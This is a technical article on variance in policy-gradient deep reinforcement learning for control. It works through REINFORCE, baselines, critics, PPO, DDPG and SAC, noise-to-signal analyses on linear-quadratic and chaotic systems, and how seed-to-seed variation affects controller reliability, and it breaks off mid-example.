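# Variance in policy-gradient deep reinforcement learning for control, and what it means for reliability

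## How policy-gradient methods train a controller, and three things called variance

Policy-gradient deep reinforcement learning methods train a neural network by trial and error to control a physical or simulated system. A training program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and adjusts the network so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. This improves the control rule directly. Peters and Bagnell's *Policy Gradient Methods* contrasts this with the traditional value-function approach, which learns how good each situation is and derives a control rule from that. Researchers have applied policy-gradient methods to walking robots, robot hands and simulated underwater vehicles.

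Almost every step of training involves chance. Two runs of the same program on the same task, differing only in their random numbers, can produce one controller that works and one that fails. Researchers call this variance, but they use the word for several different quantities, which are hard to tell apart without understanding how training works.

### The control loop

A standard teaching example is a cart with a hinged pole on top. The cart rolls along a track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. At each time step the controller reads the state s, here four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then applies an action a, a horizontal force. The dynamics (the physics of cart and pole, perhaps with some random disturbance) produce the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Each step also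 yields a reward r, say 1 for as long as the pole stays within a few degrees of vertical. An episode runs until the pole falls or 500 steps have passed, and the return G is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network with parameters θ, and it becomes the controller once training stops. During training the policy is deliberately random. Commonly, the network outputs a mean force μ(s), and the program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Without this exploration noise, training would provide no data on the effect of a slightly harder push. The algorithms described here use only the observed states and rewards, whereas a control engineer would normally design a controller from the equations of the cart and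 pole.

### The policy gradient and REINFORCE

Training aims to maximise the expected return, J(θ) = E[G], averaged over starting states, exploration noise and any randomness in the dynamics. Gradient ascent on J requires its derivative with respect to every parameter, ∇J(θ). This is hard to compute directly because changing θ changes the pushes, and the pushes change which states the cart and pole pass through in a way that depends on physics that is not built into the program.

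Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the second effect drops out. Their policy gradient theorem reads

∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s, θ) Q(s, a)

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and d(s) measures how often the policy visits s, with later visits discounted. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. The formula contains no derivative of d(s), so the program can estimate the gradient from episodes it collects with the current policy.

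When forces and angles are continuous, integrals replace the sums. A thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives sufficient conditions for this case: the sets of states and actions are closed and bounded, and the dynamics, rewards and policy are continuous with continuous derivatives. In practice, a Gaussian policy breaks the first condition because its forces have no upper bound. Implementations also commonly ignore the discount in d(s), as Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) note about their own in a footnote to *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*.

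The oldest way to turn the theorem into a program is REINFORCE, due to Ronald Williams, and its derivation takes only a few lines. Write τ for a whole episode, the sequence of states and actions. Its probability is

p(τ; θ) = p(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

∇J(θ) = ∫ G(τ) ∇p(τ; θ) dτ = E[ G(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ) ] = E[ G(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) ]

The last step works because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and neither the starting distribution nor the dynamics contain θ. The program runs a batch of episodes, computes the bracketed expression for each, averages the results, and moves θ a small step in the direction of that average. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over infinitely many batches it averages to the true gradient. A push cannot affect earlier rewards, so implementations usually multiply each term only by the rewards that follow it, which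 does not change the estimate's average over infinitely many batches.

For the Gaussian policy, the log-probability term is (a − μ(s)) ∇μ(s) / σ². Suppose the network outputs a mean force of 2 newtons, noise raises the applied force to 3, and the pole then stays up for another 150 steps. REINFORCE multiplies 150 by the change in parameters that would move the mean toward 3 newtons. But those 150 steps also depended on every later push, so a single episode is weak evidence about this push, and isolating its effect requires averaging over many episodes.

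### Baselines, advantages and critics

There is something odd in that example. Every return is positive, so REINFORCE reinforces every push it happens to sample, the good ones merely more than the bad. A baseline b(s), a prediction of the return from state s, repairs this. If the prediction was 170 steps and the pole lasted 150, the multiplier becomes −20 and the update moves away from 3 newtons. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient where it was, because

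Σₐ π(a | s, θ) ∇log π(a | s, θ) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s, θ) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

Sutton and colleagues point out that the choice of baseline can substantially change the variance of the estimate, and they recommend the best available approximation of V(s), the policy's expected return from s. With that baseline, the multiplier estimates the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is positive exactly when an action's expected return is higher than the policy's average from s. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) say in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible.

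Nobody knows the true V, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it from observed returns. As long as the critic only supplies a baseline, its mistakes cost noise and nothing else. It can also stand in for the part of the episode that has not happened yet. The estimate

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

uses one observed reward and then trusts the critic. This cuts out the randomness of all later steps, but any error in the critic now goes straight into the gradient as bias. Generalized advantage estimation, the method in that 2015 paper, adds up the δ terms from step t onward, shrinking each successive one by a further factor γλ. At λ = 1 the sum equals the observed discounted return minus the baseline, at λ = 0 only δₜ remains, and users pick something in between. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the worse of the two evils. More data will cure noise, whereas a biased gradient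 can lead to a poor solution however much data there is.

### TRPO, PPO, DDPG and SAC

A gradient gives the direction of an update but not its length. A step that is too long can ruin a working policy, which then collects the next batch of data. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits the step. TRPO weights each sampled advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, then looks for the parameters that maximise the average while keeping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) below a bound δ. The paper also proves that a related procedure never lowers the expected return. That procedure assumes exact advantages and subtracts a penalty of C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)² times the largest divergence at any state, where ε is the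 largest advantage in absolute value. At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 ε, which would make the steps tiny. TRPO replaces the penalty with the bound on average divergence and estimates everything from samples, so the guarantee does not apply to the algorithm used in practice.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which aims to limit policy changes as TRPO does, but with a simpler method. It keeps TRPO's probability ratio but clips it to a band around 1, typically from 0.8 to 1.2. If a push turned out better than expected, raising its probability improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2, and if it turned out worse, lowering its probability helps only until the ratio reaches 0.8. The program can then make several passes over the same batch of data, whereas the plain policy gradient allows one update. Ratios can still move outside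 the band, because clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't set a hard limit.

DDPG, the algorithm of Lillicrap and colleagues, gets its gradient by another route. Its policy is deterministic, a = μ(s), and its critic learns Q(s, a), the value of a particular push in a particular state. Because the critic is a differentiable network, the program can compute how the predicted return would change with slightly more force, and the chain rule carries that slope back to the policy's parameters:

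∇J(θ) ≈ E[ ∇μ(s) ∇ₐQ(s, a) ], evaluated at a = μ(s)

DDPG updates the policy using the critic's slope, rather than multiplying a log-probability by a sampled return. An inaccurate slope therefore makes the update inaccurate, and with neural networks convergence is no longer guaranteed. To stabilize the critic, the program trains it on random minibatches drawn from a replay buffer of past transitions, and computes its training targets with slowly changing copies of both networks. DDPG explores by adding noise to the policy's actions. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline, uses Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10. DDPG is an off-policy method because it can learn from old data, while REINFORCE, TRPO and PPO need fresh episodes from the current policy.

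SAC also sends gradients through a critic but keeps the policy random. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, add a bonus to each reward equal to α times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, so that training favours policies that succeed while acting as randomly as they can. SAC computes each action as a = f(ε; s), a differentiable function of the state s and noise ε drawn from a fixed distribution. Gradients can then pass through the random action by the chain rule, and Haarnoja and colleagues chose this form over the log-probability one because it has lower variance. SAC trains two critics and uses the smaller of their predictions to guard against overestimated values.

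### What a random seed fixes

A computer's random numbers come from a deterministic generator, and the random seed is the number that starts it. In a training run for the cart and pole, the seed settles:

- the initial weights of the policy network and the critic
- the exploration noise on every push
- the order of the data: how PPO shuffles a batch into minibatches, or which old transitions DDPG and SAC draw from the replay buffer
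- the cart's position and the pole's tilt at the start of each episode, along with any disturbances the simulator adds

Learning rate, network size and choice of software also change the result, but those are choices people make. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, call these extrinsic factors and count the effects of seeds among the intrinsic ones.

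The sources of randomness on the list soon affect one another. Different initial weights produce a different first push, which leads to a different state and so to different data for every later update. When one seed controls every source, comparing seeds shows how much chance matters in total, but not which source is responsible. Some software therefore uses separate seeds. *GzDRL* (2026), a package for reinforcement learning in the Gazebo robot simulator, has one seed for the learning algorithm and another for the environment, so an experimenter can vary the first while keeping the second fixed. On a real machine, seeds can't control some of the sources, such as floor friction and battery charge.

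### Three quantities called variance

Gradient noise is the variance of the estimated gradient around the true one. If we fix the parameters θ at some moment in training, collect many independent batches of episodes, and compute a gradient estimate ĝ from each, the gradient noise at that θ is the average of ‖ĝ − ∇J(θ)‖². It matters most to the algorithm designer, who chooses batch sizes, baselines and critics to reduce it.

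Run-to-run variation is a property of the whole training procedure. Training the same configuration with many seeds produces final parameters θ₁, θ₂, …, and the run-to-run variation is the spread of J(θ₁), J(θ₂), …. Anyone who claims that one algorithm beats another has to account for it, as does anyone who plans to train a controller once and use the result.

Episode-to-episode variation is the variation in return across runs of one trained controller, with θ fixed. The return varies because starting positions and disturbances differ between episodes. An operator experiences this kind of variation because they own one controller and run it many times.

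The last two are easy to confuse in test results. Suppose every controller in one batch keeps the pole up for 500 steps in half of its episodes and for 300 in the rest, while in another batch half of the controllers always reach 500 and the others always stop at 300. Testing each controller once gives the same spread of scores for both batches, but only the second contains controllers that reliably reach 500, and a single test is enough to find one. If every controller gets n independent test episodes, the variance of the average scores equals the run-to-run variance plus the mean episode-to-episode variance divided by n. A careful report gives the two separately. For robot-arm policies that learn by imitation, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) lists the spread between trained models beside the spread between re-tests of one model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning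 as a later training stage for existing models, warns against also confusing run-to-run variance with the changes in score between saved checkpoints of a single run. It argues that experimenters can work out how many seeds a claim needs only from the spread between independent runs.

The definitions do not imply that noisy gradients scatter the runs, or that scattered runs mean erratic controllers, though either link may hold in a particular case. Errors in thousands of small updates can average out, so that noisy training still ends in much the same place every time. Runs can also scatter with no gradient noise. Sutton and colleagues prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy, and a neural network may have many of those, so two sets of initial weights can lead to two different ones. The second link can fail too, since ten controllers might agree closely in average return and each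 still drop the pole from the same rare starting angle. Showing that a link holds requires an intervention. For the first link, an experimenter could quadruple the number of independent episodes behind each update, which halves the standard deviation of the gradient estimate, and see whether runs with different seeds end up closer together.

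## Theory: why the gradient estimate is noisy

The number of episodes an update needs depends on the length of the true gradient as well as on the noise around it, because noise that barely bends a long gradient can swamp a short one. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, therefore divide the gradient noise by the squared length of the true gradient:

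NSR(θ) = E‖ĝ − ∇J(θ)‖² / ‖∇J(θ)‖²

Here ĝ is the REINFORCE estimate from a single episode. A noise-to-signal ratio of 1 means that the typical error is as long as the gradient. Averaging N independent episodes divides the ratio by N. If a single episode gives a ratio of 400, each update needs 400 episodes to bring the ratio down to 1, and 40,000 to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the gradient's length. At an exact optimum, the true gradient is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

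### A one-step example

A problem with one state variable and one time step is small enough to solve on paper. The state starts at s₀, a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ₀ = 1. The controller applies a = k·s₀ + ε, where the gain k is the only parameter that training adjusts and ε is exploration noise with standard deviation σ. The next state is s₁ = s₀ + a and the reward is −s₁², so the best controller brings the state to zero. With F = 1 + k,

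s₁ = F s₀ + ε

J = −(F² + σ²)

dJ/dk = −2F

F is the fraction of the starting deviation that the controller leaves behind. At k = −1 it leaves nothing, and the gradient vanishes.

A REINFORCE program has none of these formulas to work with. It multiplies the reward by the derivative of the action's log-probability, which here is ε s₀/σ²:

ĝ = −(F s₀ + ε)² ε s₀ / σ²

Expanding the square gives F²s₀² + 2F s₀ε + ε². Only the cross term 2F s₀ε contributes to the average, which comes out at −2F, the correct gradient. The terms F²s₀² and ε² average to zero once multiplied by ε, but in any single episode they are still there and add noise. The second, fourth and sixth moments of ε are σ², 3σ⁴ and 15σ⁶, and those of s₀ are 1, 3 and 15, so

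E[ĝ²] = 15F⁴/σ² + 54F² + 15σ²

Subtracting the squared mean, 4F², leaves the gradient noise. Dividing that by 4F² gives the ratio:

NSR = 15F²/(4σ²) + 12.5 + 15σ²/(4F²)

Han and Yang's general formula for one-step linear systems gives the same result. The table lists its values for three controllers. The last column shows the ratio after the program subtracts an exact baseline, the true expected reward from s₀.

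| F | σ | Squared gradient | Gradient noise | Ratio | Ratio with exact baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 106 | 106 | 8.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 388 | 258 |

Less exploration makes the plain estimate noisier. An episode that starts near zero earns a good reward almost whatever the controller does, but the program credits the whole reward to the random part of the push. When the standard deviation σ of that random part is smaller, the factor ε/σ² tends to be larger in magnitude, so reward differences caused by the random start are multiplied by a larger number.

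Closer to the optimum, at F = 0.05, the main problem is that the gradient is small. The variance of the estimate is about a fifth of its value at F = 0.5, but the squared gradient is only a hundredth of its value there. The estimate is therefore noisier relative to the gradient, even though its variance is lower.

For any given F, the ratio is lowest when σ = |F|, where it equals 20. Keeping the ratio at 20 would mean reducing the exploration noise σ to match |F| as F shrinks, which requires knowing how far the controller is from the optimum.

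### What a baseline removes

The exact baseline in the example is V(s₀) = −(F²s₀² + σ²). Subtracting it cancels the term F²s₀², the part of the reward that depends only on the start. The second moment drops to 36F² + 10σ², and the ratio becomes

NSR = 8 + 2.5σ²/F²

With the baseline, small exploration noise no longer does harm, so the second row of the table improves from 106 to 8.1. But the baseline does not fix the vanishing signal. At F = 0.05 it lowers the ratio only from 388 to 258, because the applied noise still makes the reward fluctuate while the true gradient is almost zero.

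V is a good baseline but not the best one. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the variance under any baseline is the smallest achievable variance plus a weighted squared distance from the optimal baseline. In the example, the optimal baseline is V − 2σ², which would bring the ratio near the optimum down to 158, and the weight on the squared distance is 1/σ². This weight matters a great deal in practice because nobody has an exact baseline. With F = 0.5 and a very small σ of 0.01, the ratio is about 9,400 without a baseline and 8 with the exact V. If the baseline predicts 0.1 too much at every start, the ratio is about 108, and a smaller σ would raise it further.

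Han and Yang reach the same conclusion for linear systems in general. An exact quadratic baseline prevents the variance from blowing up at small σ, but a learned baseline does not if its error doesn't shrink along with σ.

### Longer episodes and larger systems

The standard test bed for this kind of analysis is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The state is now a vector that evolves as sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ, and the cost is quadratic in states and actions. A textbook method computes the best controller exactly. An analyst can run REINFORCE as if the matrices A and B were unknown, and use their known values to calculate how noisy the gradient estimate should be.

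Han and Yang calculate the mean and variance of the gradient estimate without sampling, for Gaussian policies with mean K sₜ and any finite number of steps T. They stack all T steps into one large single-step problem. Every later state is a linear function of the starting state and the exploration noise, so the return is a quadratic function of normally distributed variables. A classical theorem on Gaussian moments then gives the mean and variance. If the starting spread σ₀ is much larger than σ, the one-step noise grows as σ₀⁶/σ² and the ratio as σ₀²/σ². The estimate is therefore noisiest for a robot that must recover from a wide range of starting positions using a policy that hardly explores any more. For several steps, Han and Yang prove this scaling only as an upper bound.

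The effect of episode length depends on the closed-loop matrix A + BK, which describes how the system moves when the controller is running. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, determines whether a deviation dies out or grows. Han and Yang computed the exact variance for four systems with two state variables. It stayed bounded as episodes lengthened when the radius was below 1, grew roughly as a power of T when the radius was 1, and grew exponentially when it was above 1. Their theorems match this at both ends, with bounds that level off for stable loops and rise exponentially for unstable ones. The power-law growth at exactly 1 is a numerical finding. An early policy that cannot yet stabilize the system may thus give very noisy gradients at the moment when training needs them most. (Chaotic systems, which amplify small changes even while they stay within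 bounds, need a separate theory.)

Other bounds on the effect of episode length depend on how rewards add up, not on stability. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive a variance bound that grows as H³ for an episode of H steps when the reward at each step is bounded. One factor of H comes from summing the log-probability gradients, and two come from squaring a return that can be proportional to H. They credit the cubic bound partly to Zhao and colleagues (2011). If the total reward is bounded regardless of episode length, the variance bound grows only in proportion to H. The cubic bound applies to the cart and pole, where each step adds 1 point.

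The exact calculation is harder for nonlinear systems. Han and Yang extend it to systems and policies that are polynomials, but the number of terms grows very quickly with the number of steps, and they stopped at six steps for a quadratic system and three for a cubic one. The ratio rose as the policy approached the optimum in both systems, as it did in a 30-step linear example (a mass pushed by a force). Replacing the full return with the rewards that follow each action, as most implementations do, did not qualitatively change the pattern in the linear example.

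For a neural-network policy, the paper gives only an upper bound on the variance. This bound grows as 1/σ², with the fourth moment of the return, and with the sensitivity of the network's output to its parameters. The paper also notes that the best controllers for many machines switch abruptly between full force in one direction and full force in the other, which may require high sensitivity. The actual variance can still be low when the bound is high.

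Earlier work shows that such upper bounds can be loose. In *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator*, Preiss, Arnold and colleagues (2019) derived an upper bound for stable loops and compared it with the measured variance in random problems, mostly with five state variables, three actions and ten steps. Both the bound and the measured variance were lowest at an intermediate σ, as in the one-step formula, and the best σ was larger when outside disturbances were larger. But as the spectral radius approached 1, the bound rose sharply and then flattened, while the measured variance rose only moderately. The dependence on 1/σ² has firmer support. According to Han and Yang, Zhao and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of that order in 2011 for bounded states and rewards.

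### What a critic adds, and what it costs

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) analyse baselines and actor-critic methods together, as two ways of subtracting a correlated quantity from a noisy estimate. The one-step example shows how much a perfect critic could reduce the noise. The true value of an action is Q(s, a) = −(s + a)². DDPG follows the slope of this function at the policy's own action, which gives the update −2F s₀². The average update is −2F, which is the true gradient, and its noise-to-signal ratio is 2 for every F. Signal and noise shrink together as the policy improves, so the ratio no longer blows up near the optimum.

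The critic removes noise, but an error in its learned slope introduces bias. If the slope is wrong by 0.1·s₀, the average update becomes −2F + 0.1, which is zero at F = 0.05. Training therefore stops short of the optimum, and running more episodes will not correct this.

In generalized advantage estimation, λ controls the trade-off between bias and noise, and smaller values rely more on the critic. Cutting episodes short also reduces noise but adds bias, and it doesn't require a critic. For a stable linear system with discount factor γ, *On the Analysis of Model-free Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2020) shows that as the episode length L increases, the bound on the bias shrinks in proportion to γ^(L+1), while the bound on the estimate's mean square grows as L³.

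Wei and colleagues measured the trade directly. They describe each estimator by two numbers. Its alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average and the true gradient, so c is 1 if the average points exactly the right way. Its noise scale ν is its variance divided by the squared length of its own average, which for an unbiased estimator is the noise-to-signal ratio. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is then approximately

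c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches reduce ν/B but cannot raise the result above c. A biased critic with a small ν should therefore perform better when episodes are scarce, but may perform worse when they are plentiful.

To test this, they compared PPO, which they trained with a critic, with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has no critic and instead uses the mean return of a group of episodes from the same start as its baseline. The control tasks were Pendulum, in which a motor swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a plane. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 steps, batches ranged from 4 to 65,536 episodes, and they ran each setting with five seeds. At the smallest batch sizes, PPO did better in every case except five-step Pendulum. At the largest, GRPO did better or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. In Pendulum, GRPO outperformed a PPO that relied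 heavily on its critic once batches reached 4 episodes for 5-step episodes, 256 for 25-step episodes and 65,536 for 200-step episodes.

The gradient measurements fit this pattern. Wei and colleagues froze policies at intervals during training and computed a reference gradient for each from about two million episodes. The table gives GRPO's noise scale, averaged over checkpoints taken while the policies were still improving.

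| Steps per episode | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

Making episodes forty times as long raised the noise scale 41-fold in Pendulum and 28-fold in HalfCheetah, though most of the increase came between 5 and 25 steps. The tasks gave a bounded reward at the end of the episode. In theory, the noise scale in such tasks grows at most in proportion to episode length if the true gradient does not shrink. In HalfCheetah, PPO's estimates were less well aligned than GRPO's at every checkpoint after the start of training. PPO's estimates had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so accepting bias from a learned critic does not always reduce noise. Using the critic only as a baseline (λ = 1) gave nearly the same scores as relying lightly on its predictions.

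Wei and colleagues left late checkpoints out of these averages because the noise scale rises sharply once a run's score levels off and the true gradient becomes small. The one-step example predicts this effect, and these measurements show it in neural networks, using an accurate reference gradient. Each measured policy came from a single training seed. The formula for the cosine applies only to one update at a fixed policy, and PPO and GRPO may take different paths over many updates.

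### Do baselines work by reducing variance?

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) found that something other than lower variance explained the large gains reported for baselines that depend on the action as well as the state. Several groups had developed these baselines around 2017, on the long-held assumption that a baseline helps by lowering the variance and that a better baseline lowers it more.

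The gradient estimate varies because the program visits only a limited number of states, tries a single action in each, and then sees only one continuation of the episode. A baseline can reduce only the variance that comes from sampling the action. In simulated running tasks, including a humanoid, a learned action-dependent baseline left about as much variance as a learned ordinary one, and both left far more than nearly exact versions computed from many extra episodes.

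Tucker and colleagues traced the gains reported for the new baselines to details of the code. In one such method, Q-Prop, a normalization step rescaled one part of the estimate but not the term meant to keep it unbiased. With the error corrected, Q-Prop did no better than TRPO. Another group had reported a reduction in variance of up to six orders of magnitude, which Tucker and colleagues attributed to a poorly fitted value function. An ordinary baseline gave a comparable reduction. They got consistent improvements by giving the value function information about the time remaining in the episode. They disputed the benefit of the new baselines but still held that a more accurate critic helps by removing noise.

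*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compares baselines that give the same variance. Its main example is a bandit, a problem with a single decision and no dynamics, in which three actions pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The algorithm is the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. In this bandit, that means dividing the update by the probability of the action taken. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so it is the same for baselines half a point above and half a point below the one that minimizes it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended on the best action, but some runs with the lower one settled permanently on the action that pays 0.7.

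When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the program raises the probability of whatever action it just tried, tries it again, and soon stops sampling the others. With a high baseline, most rewards fall below it, and the program keeps sampling other actions. Chung and colleagues proved that in this bandit the minimum-variance baseline can make the policy converge to a bad action with positive probability, while another baseline with larger variance leads to the best action with probability 1. In a two-action version with a deliberately low baseline, they ran 100 trials at each of three step sizes. The policy ended on the wrong action in 5%, 14% and 22% of trials, with the rate rising as the step size increased.

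In a follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) showed that the variance of the natural policy gradient is unbounded with or without a baseline. Yet the algorithm converges to the best policy with probability 1 when it uses the value function as baseline and a suitably controlled step size, while without a baseline it may never reach that policy. Variance reduction can't explain this difference, which Mei and colleagues attribute to the baseline making updates less aggressive. As the policy concentrates on one action, the gap between that action's reward and the policy's average reward closes, so further samples of that action barely change the policy.

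It is unclear how much of this carries over to control, because the proofs concern the natural gradient and a finite set of actions, whereas a motor torque is continuous. In the two-action bandit, the ordinary policy gradient has bounded variance, and Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result in its favour. Wei and colleagues also found that a critic helped most when there were few episodes, which suggests that noise still matters for control. Still, the bandit examples show that equal gradient noise does not imply equal reliability, since one training procedure can produce good policies in some runs and bad ones in others while another with the same noise does not.

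### From a noisy gradient to a failed run

In many programs σ is itself a trainable parameter, and training reduces it. In the one-step example dJ/dσ = −2σ, so any exploration noise lowers the expected reward and gradient ascent removes it. More generally, Han and Yang prove that for LQR with penalized actions, the gradient with respect to log σ is zero only at σ = 0. Successful training therefore moves σ toward zero, where the plain REINFORCE estimate is noisiest.

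Han and Yang also prove that, for any distance R, once σ is small enough, the next gradient step has a positive probability of moving σ more than R from zero. The theorem assumes that the program adjusts σ by gradient steps, that the true gradient goes continuously to zero at σ = 0, and that the variance of the gradient noise is at least c/σ² for some positive constant c. It does not quantify the probability, which could be minute, or cover the return afterwards. Its assumptions fit programs that adjust σ directly, but Han and Yang's experiments adjust log σ. In the one-step formula, the noise in the gradient of log σ stays bounded as σ shrinks, while the noise in the gradient of the gains grows without bound.

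PPO can fail on a task as simple as the one-step example. In *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control*, Zhang, Li and Li (2020) tested it on a single decision with cost a², where the best action is always zero. Across 100 independent runs, PPO typically approached the optimum, then oscillated and diverged. Zhang, Li and Li attribute this to a typical sample's gradient being proportional to 1/σ. As exploration decreases, a single update can therefore move the mean action far from a nearly optimal value. A tighter clipping range delayed the instability but did not prevent it. Setting a minimum σ² reduced the cost, but training remained unstable. They say TRPO avoids the problem because it searches for a safe step length before each update.

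Zhang and colleagues also tried adding an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness like the one in SAC. It stabilized training but worsened final performance. In the one-step example, a bonus of τ times the entropy holds the exploration noise at σ² = τ/2 instead of letting it fall to zero. This limits the term 15F²/(4σ²), but the other variable term, 15σ²/(4F²), still grows without limit as F approaches 0. Han and Yang add that noisy updates can push σ well below its target, and the bonus then no longer limits the first term.

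The clearest evidence that sampling noise can cause collapse is an experiment of theirs on the quadratic system

s′ = s + 0.05(−s² + a)

with reward −s² − a² and six steps per episode. They trained the policy with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts its step sizes using past gradients, and a small batch of 64 episodes. The policy came close to the optimum and hovered there. Then one inaccurate step pushed log σ down, the noise-to-signal ratio shot up, and performance collapsed. With a larger batch the collapse still happened, but later. With the exact gradient in place of the estimate it did not happen at all. In this system, then, sampling error was necessary for the collapse. It need not have been sufficient, as optimizer settings can produce collapses too.

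Han and Yang's evidence from neural networks is weaker. In pendulum, Hopper (a one-legged robot) and HalfCheetah tasks, drops in performance coincided with swings in the estimated ratio. They estimated this ratio by sampling for up to a minute per iteration. But when they tested such sampling on a system whose exact ratio they could compute, even ten minutes per iteration failed to reproduce the trend. Even if the swings and drops did occur together, that would not show which caused the other.

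Preiss and colleagues found a case where the variance of the gradient estimate was a poor guide to learning speed. They ran REINFORCE on an LQR problem with ten seeds per setting, starting from a barely stable controller, and tested the learned controllers with all noise switched off. More exploration noise always sped up learning, even where it increased the variance. This may be because exploration over several steps also spreads out the later states and so makes the true gradient larger, an effect that Han and Yang's multi-step formula allows for. When exploration noise was very small and outside disturbances were large, training became unstable and results varied widely between seeds, as expected from the 1/σ² scaling.

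Han and Yang call a formal account of how the ratio leads to instability an open question. Their exact results cover REINFORCE with Gaussian policies on small linear and polynomial systems. The formulas do not include PPO's clipping or Adam's running averages of past gradients, and DDPG and SAC use a different gradient estimate. The formulas also do not predict how much a control policy's final performance will vary between seeds. The closest result is Chung and colleagues' lower bound on the probability that a run chooses the wrong action forever, which applies to a two-action problem with no system to control.

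## Theory: when the controlled system amplifies small changes

Collecting more episodes reduces noise in the gradient estimate, but this only helps if the return has a usable gradient. Some controlled systems amplify small changes so strongly that the return varies erratically with the policy's parameters. The gradient may then not exist, or may be accurate only for parameter changes too small to be useful.

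### How fast nearby trajectories separate

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with SAC. They then switched off all randomness and ran the same controller from starting postures that differed only in torso angle, shifted by 0.0005 degrees either way. The runs diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed substantially.

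The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ measures this sensitivity. Two trajectories that start a tiny distance d apart are about d·e^(λt) apart after t steps. If λ is negative, the distance shrinks toward zero. If λ is 0.1 per step, the distance doubles about every seven steps. In a chaotic system, λ is positive but the motion stays bounded, so the distance grows exponentially only until it is about as large as the range of the motion. In an unstable linear system, the distance can grow without bound, and gradient noise grows exponentially with episode length.

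The exponent λ depends on both the machine and its controller. Young and Pugeault measured it in seven simulated tasks and found λ = 0 in all of them when the controller did nothing. Trained controllers raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

### A return without a slope

A small change in the parameters has effects that grow as e^(λt), while discounting shrinks later rewards as γᵗ. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, worked out what happens when the growth is faster, which means λ > −ln γ. Their theorem then guarantees only that

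|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C ‖θ′ − θ‖^α, with α = −ln γ / λ

This property is called Hölder continuity with exponent α. When α = 1, the change in return is at most proportional to the change in parameters (Lipschitz continuity). When α is below 1, the bound allows the curve to be infinitely steep at a point, as √x is at zero. If the largest exponent for which the bound holds at a point is below 1, the function has no derivative there. A graph that behaves like this everywhere can be a fractal, rough at every magnification.

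The theorem assumes a deterministic policy, a fixed starting state and rewards summed over infinitely many steps. It also assumes that states stay within a bounded set, that the dynamics, the cost and the policy are locally Lipschitz, and that the separation between trajectories never exceeds a constant times d·e^(λt).

A one-dimensional system, close to one in the paper, shows where α comes from. The state starts at 0, an unstable balance point, and cannot leave the range from −1 to 1. At each step the controlled system multiplies the state by 1.105, so λ = 0.1, and adds a small bias b, a policy parameter. The cost per step is the distance from 0. The state never moves if b = 0, but any positive b eventually drives it to 1, where it stays. Making b smaller only delays this.

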